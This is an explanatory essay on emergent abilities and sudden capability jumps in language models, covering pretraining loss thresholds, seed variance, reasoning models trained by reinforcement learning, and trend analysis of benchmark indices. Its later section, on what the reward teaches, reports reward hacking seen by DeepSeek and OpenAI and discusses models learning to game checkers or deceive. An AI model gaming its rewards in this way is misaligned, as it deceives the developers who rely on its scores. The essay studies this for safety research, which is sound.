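The number of parameters may be the wrong variable, because a small model trained for longer can outperform a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same on 12 test sets, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

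On eight of the test sets, scores rose steadily from the start of training as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The four were MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a Chinese exam test; and two versions of the GSM8K school math problems, one in English and one translated into Chinese. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with a higher pretraining loss lack and models with a lower pretraining loss have.

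This definition covers jumps during training as well as jumps between model sizes, since both training and size lower the loss. It can also be turned back into a threshold for size. If the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant, and the ability appears at loss η, then the smallest model that has it contains

N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. A small error in η can make a large difference here. With an illustrative α of 0.1, shrinking the gap between η and L∞ by 10% makes the required model almost three times as large. A developer could therefore know the threshold in loss quite well and still be unsure which model will cross it.

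Du and colleagues also questioned the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that had made emergence seem to disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when they used this score. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated but no better at identifying the right answer, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is not evidence that the tested ability improved. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score improved beyond 0.75 only after the loss had fallen below the threshold, and the probability of the correct answer showed the same turning point.

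These thresholds remained under continuous scoring, but each marks the start of a gradual climb, not a sudden jump. The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues caution that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### Skills learned one at a time

The staggered drops that Kangaslahti and colleagues found beneath smooth loss curves fit the quantization model of neural scaling, which Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark proposed in 2023. As Baherwani and colleagues summarize the theory, a language model learns discrete skills, each abruptly, and the many drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

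A simple calculation shows how the sum can follow a power law. Suppose the kth most common skill matters for a share of the text proportional to 1/k², each missing skill adds the same loss wherever it matters, and models learn the most common skills first. A model with n skills then has a remaining loss proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …

which is close to 1/n. Learning the hundredth skill removes about 1% of the remaining loss and learning the thousandth removes about 0.1%. The curve looks smooth after the first few skills, although a test of any single skill would show a jump.

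The quantization model would also explain why the loss on addition can fall much faster than the loss on text in general, since learning to add barely changes a model's average loss.

On this account, a general capability jump should become less likely as models improve, because each new skill affects less of the text than the one before. This assumes that a skill's practical value depends on how often text calls for it, but the two may have little to do with each other. Few documents require keeping track of a plan over several weeks, yet an agent that could do so could take on many more jobs. The calculation also assumes that skills are separate. In a capability overhang, one late skill makes many earlier ones usable, so its effect on performance could be far larger than its effect on the loss.

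### Models of the same size that succeed or fail

Researchers usually train one model of each size, which hides differences due to luck. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from 200 seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model could pass only if it had learned a method that works beyond the lengths it had seen.

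At many model sizes, most runs did either well or poorly. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The share of runs that exceeded 20% accuracy rose more gradually, apart from one early step, and so did the average accuracy of those runs.

Suppose a training run's chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that successful runs score 95% while failed ones score 5%. The average score rises steadily from 14% to 86%. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 5% and 95%, and may conclude that the ability appears suddenly at whichever size happened to produce the first successful run.

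Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each sum, they measured the model's highest loss on any digit, which changes continuously, and the groups remained. Individual models did differ sharply, which counts against the idea that a better scoring rule will always reveal smooth progress. The results also count against the idea that an ability appears at a fixed size. No runs succeeded below a minimum size, but that minimum was three layers in one series of models and two attention heads per layer in another, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

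Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so for the next experiment the researchers took existing Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while another reached at least 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored near or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all did so with only 10% MMLU questions. The loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, while the loss on the training data as a whole formed a single smooth cluster.

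The high and low groups on MMLU differed in a fairly trivial skill, answering in the multiple-choice format. Models in the high group had relearned it, in some cases along with some of their former knowledge, and models in the low group had not. The experiment shows that luck can decide whether a language model picks up a format. It provides much less evidence about reasoning or knowledge, and the damaged and partly retrained models are only a stand-in for separate training runs.

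A third experiment trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on the structure of the sentence, which is correct in English, and one based only on the order of the words. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different questions. Three-layer models scored around 70%, a sign that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule and applied it every time.

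The larger models in Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs usually acquired an ability earlier in training, which may explain part of their higher success rate.

### Why the right attention pattern is hard to find

The Pythia experiments also pointed to a cause. When the researchers gave a model the attention patterns it was about to learn, it could do most of a task early. To continue a repeated sequence, the model needed at least two complementary patterns, one that looks at the previous token and one that finds the token to copy, much as induction heads do. The researchers had picked the 16 heads whose patterns helped most, so the result shows that those patterns were nearly sufficient, but other parts of the network may have changed at the same time.

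Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary language, so Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks where they could specify it. In one, the network receives 16 random input bits and has to produce a row of output bits. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. Computing an output bit is easy once the network attends to the right three input bits.

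The search is hard because attending to only two of the three relevant bits doesn't reduce the loss, since the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. In the drop that the researchers examined, two heads had just begun attending to the right bits for one position of the second row. With different seeds, the network solved the positions in different orders.

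To confirm that the search was the obstacle, the researchers added a bias that directed every head toward the correct bits. The network then learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

They also varied how many bits each answer depended on. With eight-bit rows, the network could learn every version. With 32-bit rows, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible combinations of bits follows a similar pattern. A 32-bit row has 32 combinations of one bit and only one of all 32, but about 600 million combinations of 16. An eight-bit row has only 70 combinations of four.

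The other task used cellular automata, in which each cell depends on the cell in the same position in the previous row and that cell's two neighbors. The network has to find this simple pattern in a long sequence. Longer rows made the initial plateau longer and the drop in loss sharper, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the network had a similar bias toward the relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps for rows of any length.

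More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed set of learned connections between positions, learned the bit task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata. If many abilities in language models are delayed because they depend on hard-to-find patterns, a network design that finds such patterns faster could bring a broad jump in the next generation by making all of those abilities appear earlier. No one has shown this outside artificial tasks.

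It is also unclear whether the progress behind the drops is itself abrupt. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reports that on parity problems, the type of calculation in the bit task, another measure can improve gradually while accuracy jumps. By contrast, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small language model's output, including word length and vocabulary, broke from their trends at the same point in training. Progress inside a network can be gradual on one measure and abrupt on another, as it was in grokking.

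### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Wei and colleagues had already noticed a possible warning sign on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps, where the loss on the correct answer fell with scale even among small models whose scores were still near chance. In 2022 some alignment researchers thought developers could anticipate dangerous abilities by measuring how much probability a model gives to, say, a deceptive reply. Developers could then check whether that probability rises with scale long before the model can deceive anyone effectively. The researchers expected this to show whether a behavior would emerge, but not when.

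Critics pointed out that a rising probability can be misleading. In Wei and colleagues' data, larger models at first gave more probability to both correct and incorrect options on average, and the two probabilities diverged only at a little over 10^22 training operations. A useful forecast would require comparing the probability of the right answer with those of plausible wrong ones. A model may also give more probability to a deceptive reply only because it has become better at writing coherent replies of every kind.

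A further objection is that the loss may improve smoothly on nearly all tasks, including those that never jump. To show that loss curves can warn of a jump, someone would have to predict the results of large models from small ones before seeing them. Wei and colleagues could not use the improvements they found to predict the scale at which a jump would occur. Arithmetic has an answer key and a known scoring rule, but situational awareness and plans to deceive have no such key, so a tester who measures the loss on the wrong sentences may see no warning.

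*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses finetuning to forecast jumps. Models that are too small to do a task from a prompt can sometimes do it after extra training on that task. This training moves the threshold toward smaller models, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. The researchers measured this shift and extrapolated back to zero examples to estimate the threshold for ordinary prompting.

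They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, using only models below the threshold. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range would not have covered the gap between GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions, because the larger one used more than 13 times as much compute. The method also works only for tasks that the developer has already thought to test.

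The experiments with many seeds suggest a cheaper precaution, which is to train small models repeatedly with different seeds. This could reveal that an ability is within reach while most models of that size still lack it. If 10% of runs at a given size acquire an ability, a developer who trains one model has a 90% chance of missing it, while one who trains ten has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. The method will not work if the small models are below the minimum size for the task, because every run will fail.

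CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer for policymakers, says attempts to predict capabilities before scaling have had decidedly mixed results. It adds that people sometimes find simple techniques that greatly improve a model long after training ends, and no forecast from training curves would include those improvements.

### Single skills and broad test scores

The best evidence for sudden jumps comes from individual networks during training. They learn to continue a sequence, or to find the bits that determine an answer, within a short part of training, and the change still appears on continuous measures. Evidence across model sizes favors more gradual improvement, with larger models more likely to succeed and often succeeding earlier in training.

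Each abrupt improvement that these studies isolated was in a single skill. Scores on a broad test can still rise quickly if one skill affects the whole score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but a model that can't answer in the required format fails all of them, whatever it knows. Once it learns the format, it can use knowledge it already had, which is called a capability overhang. This may explain some of the early jumps on MMLU, but probably not the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, another multiple-choice exam with a similar prompt. The four tests that shared that threshold were less varied than they seem, since two contained exam questions and the other two contained the same math problems in different languages.

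The broadest candidates on Wei and colleagues' list are two methods that apply to many kinds of task, so a model that becomes large enough to benefit from either could improve on all of them together. The first, asking for intermediate steps before the answer, began to beat ordinary prompting at about 100 billion parameters. The second, training models to follow written instructions, made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. Later work got instruction training to help an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so this threshold also depended on the method.

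None of these studies measures a learned objective. The closest test on the 2022 list is TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Larger GPT-3 models repeated human falsehoods more often than smaller ones, while DeepMind's Gopher, on a multiple-choice version, jumped to more than 20% above chance at 280 billion parameters. The test can't show whether a model with a higher score knows more or is more inclined to tell the truth.

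The grammar experiment is a closer parallel, although a rule of grammar isn't an aim. Its training questions fit both rules, and larger models followed a rule more consistently, but not necessarily the intended one. If the same were true of aims, two runs of the same training recipe could produce equally capable systems with different aims, and safety tests on one would be weak evidence about the other. Testing this would require many runs of a model capable enough to have recognizable aims, and so far researchers have repeated runs in large numbers only with small models and narrow tasks.

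## Reinforcement learning on reasoning, from 2024 to 2026

In 2022, people got a language model to write out intermediate steps by asking for them in the prompt. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write better steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in text before it answers. The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or coding tasks with tests, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

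### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program rewards the correct ones, and every answer then receives a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect.

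If all 16 attempts fail, however, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems that would extend its abilities the most. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 19% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups, and at 0.1%, in 98%.

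The signal grows as the model improves, which can produce a plateau followed by a jump. A toy model shows the shape. Suppose training adjusts only the log odds of success, and ignore the division by the standard deviation. The success rate p then grows at a rate of p²(1 − p)²:

| Rise in success rate | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 |

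A model that starts at 0.1% spends 97% of this time below 10%, while one that starts at 10% has no plateau. Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it.

### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong US high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that training had taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed. The published curves show accuracy rising smoothly, without a jump, against the logarithm of the computing power spent on training or on thinking about each problem.

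DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" gradually became five to seven times as common. But the word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek described this as an "aha moment".

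Accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. This change caused the clearest jump in the curves and may also have contributed to the increased use of the word "wait". Otherwise the improvement was fairly gradual, as the toy model would predict for a system that already solved about one AIME problem in six.

Progress that is gradual over training steps can still be fast in calendar time. R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points in about 198 hours, or just over eight days, so someone who tested the model only before and after the run would have seen a sudden jump. The run used 512 chips, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000.

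### The case that training only sharpens

A higher score does not show that a model has learned to solve new problems, since it may only have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt counts as solved after k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Two invented models show how the number of attempts can reverse a ranking:

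| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: solves every problem 1% of the time | 1% | 92% |
| Trained model: solves half the problems 90% of the time and the rest never | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved almost no problem that the base model could not.

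Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised scores at every number of attempts they tested.

Studies of the networks' internals also suggest that much of the skill exists before reinforcement learning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, let base models write the answers but added small steering signals to their activations. Each signal prompted one kind of step, such as checking a result, and a reasoning model's activations determined which signal to add. This closed about 76% of the performance gap between base models and models trained by reinforcement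 learning, but only 11% for distilled models. The method adds signals only where the two models would write different tokens, so it also helps the base model by identifying where its reasoning is about to depart from the trained model's.

However, the skill may not be ready for use. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identified a direction in a base model's activations that made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack in its written reasoning, but did not have this effect on the base model itself. Reasoning training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behavior. The change needed to improve reasoning can be small. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), training a single steering vector with the rest of the model frozen recovered a substantial part of the gain from full training.

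*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which strategies a 1.5-billion-parameter model knew for solving arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. The researchers first taught models one strategy or both, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew only one strategy leveled off at 50–60% accuracy and never discovered the other. A model that knew both initially chose between them at random but quickly learned which to use and exceeded 95%. In these experiments, reinforcement learning improved existing strategies but produced no new ones.

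### The DELTA study

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, reported the most striking evidence on the other side. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test problems even with 128 attempts at each.

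Ordinary training failed, as expected when every attempt scores zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, while almost no program passed every test. They then continued training that model but rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. The success rate then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole test set.

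The scarcity of correct programs explains the long wait. The model wrote 768 programs per step, so a success rate of 0.1% would have produced only about three correct programs every four steps. Partial credit had made these rare successes possible, and each one made the next more likely.

The difference between discovering a skill and sharpening one is partly a matter of degree. Even with no successes in 12,800 attempts, the average success rate could be as high as about 0.02%. But raising such a low rate to nearly 100% would have the same practical effect as discovering the skill, and a normal safety test would have missed the ability beforehand.

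Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking. Unlike the training score in modular arithmetic, however, the training reward itself stayed near zero and then jumped. A developer could therefore see the change as it happened, but could not predict it from the reward curve.

Earlier practice on related puzzles could also produce the jump in place of partial credit, but only if the puzzles had the right structure. Practice on matching patterns on the tape led to near-complete success, while practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number did not help much. On a harder family of puzzles, even training with partial credit never produced a complete solution.

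### What transferred in DELTA

For a separate test of transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. It trained for 300 steps on basic versions of six kinds of problem, involving such features as rotating boxes, gravity or several balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The researchers then tested it on problems of increasing novelty:

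| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard level | under 10% |
| New combinations, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new behavior, such as a perfectly repeating path | near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the new combinations before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that simulations combine easily because a program can join the code for each feature. Combining skills was harder in the mathematics problems of *OMEGA* (2025), where models often scored above 69% on separate skills but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero there too.

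The failures on qualitatively new problems show that reward can make a skill reliable across many variations without teaching the model to find a different kind of solution. But the model was small and its training run was short, so these failures do not establish a limit for the far larger systems that companies train.

### When reward training adds something new

Other experiments suggest that new abilities appear when the model has the necessary component skills and some of its attempts earn a reward. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model that first learned the component skills and then practiced combining them by reinforcement learning reached 36.9% on the study's zero-shot test. A model that learned from worked examples of the combined task reached 10.5%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown,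 a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Skills learned by reinforcement learning carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with unfamiliar structures, though certain lopsided structures remained difficult.

Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to supply the missing reward. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and trained it with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ideas presumably came from the teacher, so this is weaker evidence of unaided discovery than DELTA.

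Yue and colleagues report results for common training recipes and leave open whether larger runs or better exploration would do more. DELTA shows that a different reward can take a model past the apparent limit, so a plateau under one recipe is poor evidence that a model cannot learn a task.

### Why some reward curves jump

The mix of easy and hard problems helps explain why R1-Zero improved gradually and DELTA's model did not. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified transformer that already knows how to perform each step and must learn to chain steps. If each level of difficulty requires only slightly longer chains than the last, progress on one level makes the next learnable before training stalls. If the next level requires chains many times longer, the reward stays flat for a long time and then rises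 abruptly. In experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths, training sets with closely spaced lengths produced steady progress, while sets with wide gaps produced delayed jumps or plateaus that did not end during training.

A developer can therefore make this kind of jump less likely by filling the gaps in the training problems. But a large mixed set of problems may only hide the jump rather than prevent it. Sun and colleagues warn that averages conceal what happens on the hardest problems, so average reward could rise smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly, much as average loss falls smoothly in pretraining while individual skills appear suddenly.

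### How far reasoning skill spreads

The first reasoning models improved on earlier models in many subjects, but unevenly. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, o1's single-attempt accuracy exceeded GPT-4o's by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. It also outscored GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects. People did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, on some writing tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

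DeepSeek's finished R1 model shows a similar pattern when compared with the company's earlier V3. R1 raised the rating on the programming contest site Codeforces from 1134 to 2029, but raised the share of real software issues resolved only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having little reinforcement learning data for software engineering. R1 did better than V3 on short factual questions in English but worse on those in Chinese. R1 also received other kinds of training, so reinforcement learning on reasoning does not account for every difference.

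Experiments that train a model on one field and test it on another measure breadth more cleanly. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles improved its mathematics. Its science improved somewhat after training in other fields, but its logic and puzzle-solving barely did. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reviews similar results and links the strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to how much of each was in the pretraining data. On that account, reinforcement learning draws out knowledge the model already has, and how broadly the model improves depends on what it was pretrained on.

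Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on math answers improved their choices among programs, but training on programs helped little with math, perhaps because unit tests are a less reliable guide to correctness. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, which raised their scores on four ordinary math benchmarks. This transfer came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating examples.

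Gains shrink as tasks become less like the training task. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that math training preserved or slightly improved scores on general reasoning and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that math training did little harm to other skills but brought only limited gains outside mathematics. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on basic data structure operations improved only slightly on tasks that needed an operation not included in that training. They also improved little when a familiar task was presented as a story about patients booking appointments.

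The evidence supports a gain across checkable, multi-step problems, with much weaker effects elsewhere. However, these studies mostly used small models and one or two training fields. A company that trains a large model on many fields could improve it broadly even if little skill transfers between fields.

### A reasoning habit as the missing skill

When a model has a capability overhang, one learned habit can improve its performance in many fields at once. If a model performs each step of a task correctly 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without error about 35% of the time. If it then learns to check its work and repair nine errors in ten, its accuracy per step rises to 99% and its success on ten steps rises to about 90%. The model can then apply its existing knowledge of physics or programming to longer problems.

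The same arithmetic explains why the gain would be uneven. Checking helps most when a task has many steps and the model can recognize a mistake, but does little when a question depends on one fact the model never learned. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a survey of step-by-step prompting, which helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation and adds little on many knowledge-heavy tests.

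*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model lacks the habit of backtracking, or recovering from wrong turns. Reinforcement learning alone failed on Sudoku, where the reward stayed at the 0.1 points given for using the right format. The researchers then trained models on worked solutions that included wrong turns and recoveries before applying reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 32.1% when each example contained five recoveries, compared with 11.8% when the examples went straight to the answer. The best number of recoveries was one for Countdown and none for an easier pattern puzzle, so although backtracking is a general method, a model still has to learn when to use it.

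A habit like this could spread suddenly if it were all a model lacked in many fields. Venhoff and colleagues' results make that plausible within mathematics, the field they tested. No experiment here shows one habit improving performance in many unrelated fields at once.

### What the reward teaches the model to aim at

Reinforcement learning shapes a model's skills and aims with the same updates. Rewarding a correct answer strengthens whatever produced it, which may include a tendency to look for the truth. If the reward measures what the developer wants, more training can improve the model's skill and reinforce the intended aim together. Capability therefore need not generalize further than alignment, as the sharp left turn hypothesis predicts it will.

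The checker usually tests only the final answer. For 2 of the 25 hard problems that Yue and colleagues examined, the trained model reached the right answer but never through sound reasoning. Those answers would earn the same reward as correctly reasoned ones. A program with a bug can likewise pass every available test. Rewarding such outputs can strengthen an aim of satisfying the checker, and a model that learns to game its rewards may then misbehave more widely.

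DeepSeek observed reward hacking, meaning high scores obtained through flaws in the reward, when it used another neural network to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek used rule-based checks for reasoning problems and limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. OpenAI also observed instances of reward hacking when it tested o1.

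OpenAI's safety results are more encouraging. It taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and the model responded safely to 93.4% of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The model both reasoned better and behaved more safely, though a test of refusals cannot show what goals the model has. OpenAI chose not to train the hidden reasoning to comply with its policies, because it wanted to be able to check that reasoning for signs of manipulation.

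If reward mostly selects among strategies a model already has, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues found, it may also select among aims the model already has. After pretraining, a model could have both an aim of being right and an aim of passing the check, and reward would favor whichever scored better. The two aims would lead to mostly the same answers in mathematics with a reliable answer key, but their answers could differ much more in legal advice and research planning, which have no answer key.

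## Whether frontier models have jumped in general capability

Most of the experiments on search, grokking and reward training used small models and one kind of task, so the main evidence on whether the largest commercial models have jumped in general capability has to be their test scores over time.

No single test can supply that evidence for long, because weak models fail almost every question and strong ones soon pass almost all of them. For example, the longest task in METR's time-horizon test takes a person 30 hours. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would have a horizon of about 40 hours. A test can't measure how far a model has jumped once the model exceeds its scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*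 that by November the skills that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Researchers therefore combine many tests into an index.

### Telling a jump from a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to build such an index from several mathematics benchmarks. The method assumes that a model answers a question correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

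where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model gets 50% of the questions at its own level right, 73% of those one unit easier and 88% of those two units easier. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, provided the tests are linked by models that took both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

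On a graph of the index over time, a jump raises the line without changing its slope, while a faster trend makes the line steeper. If the best models gain 6 points a year, a one-time jump of 7 points puts them 7 points above the old trend permanently. A switch to 14 points a year puts them 7 points above it after ten and a half months and 16 points above it after two years. A single model 7 points above the old trend could therefore reflect either change, and only the scores of later models can show which one occurred.

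An index also depends on which tests go into it. If most of them cover mathematics and programming, a leap in those two fields will raise the index a lot even if models have improved at nothing else.

### What reasoning models did to the trend

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this approach to four measures: its general Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine learning code. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Curves that overfit the earlier data score badly on this test because they predict the later data poorly.

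Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher, which is a one-off jump, and rose two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it jumped.

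Individual scores give a rough idea of the jump's size. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models gained 14. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best non-reasoning model of that month, scored 132.7. The 4-point gap equals about eight months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate, but o1-mini's 90% interval is 5 points wide.

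DeepSeek offers a cleaner comparison, because it built V3 and the reasoning model R1 on the same base model and released them 25 days apart. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. At the old rate, the field would have taken about 13 months to gain those 6.6 points. The steeper slope would add as much again in only about ten months, so the lasting change in slope soon mattered more than the jump.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work. It also warns that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

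Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the natural explanation for the other three. Their tests come largely from mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers and companies have deliberately trained models to improve. But within the same few months, developers also began using more computing power for each answer, so the two causes can't be separated using the trend lines.

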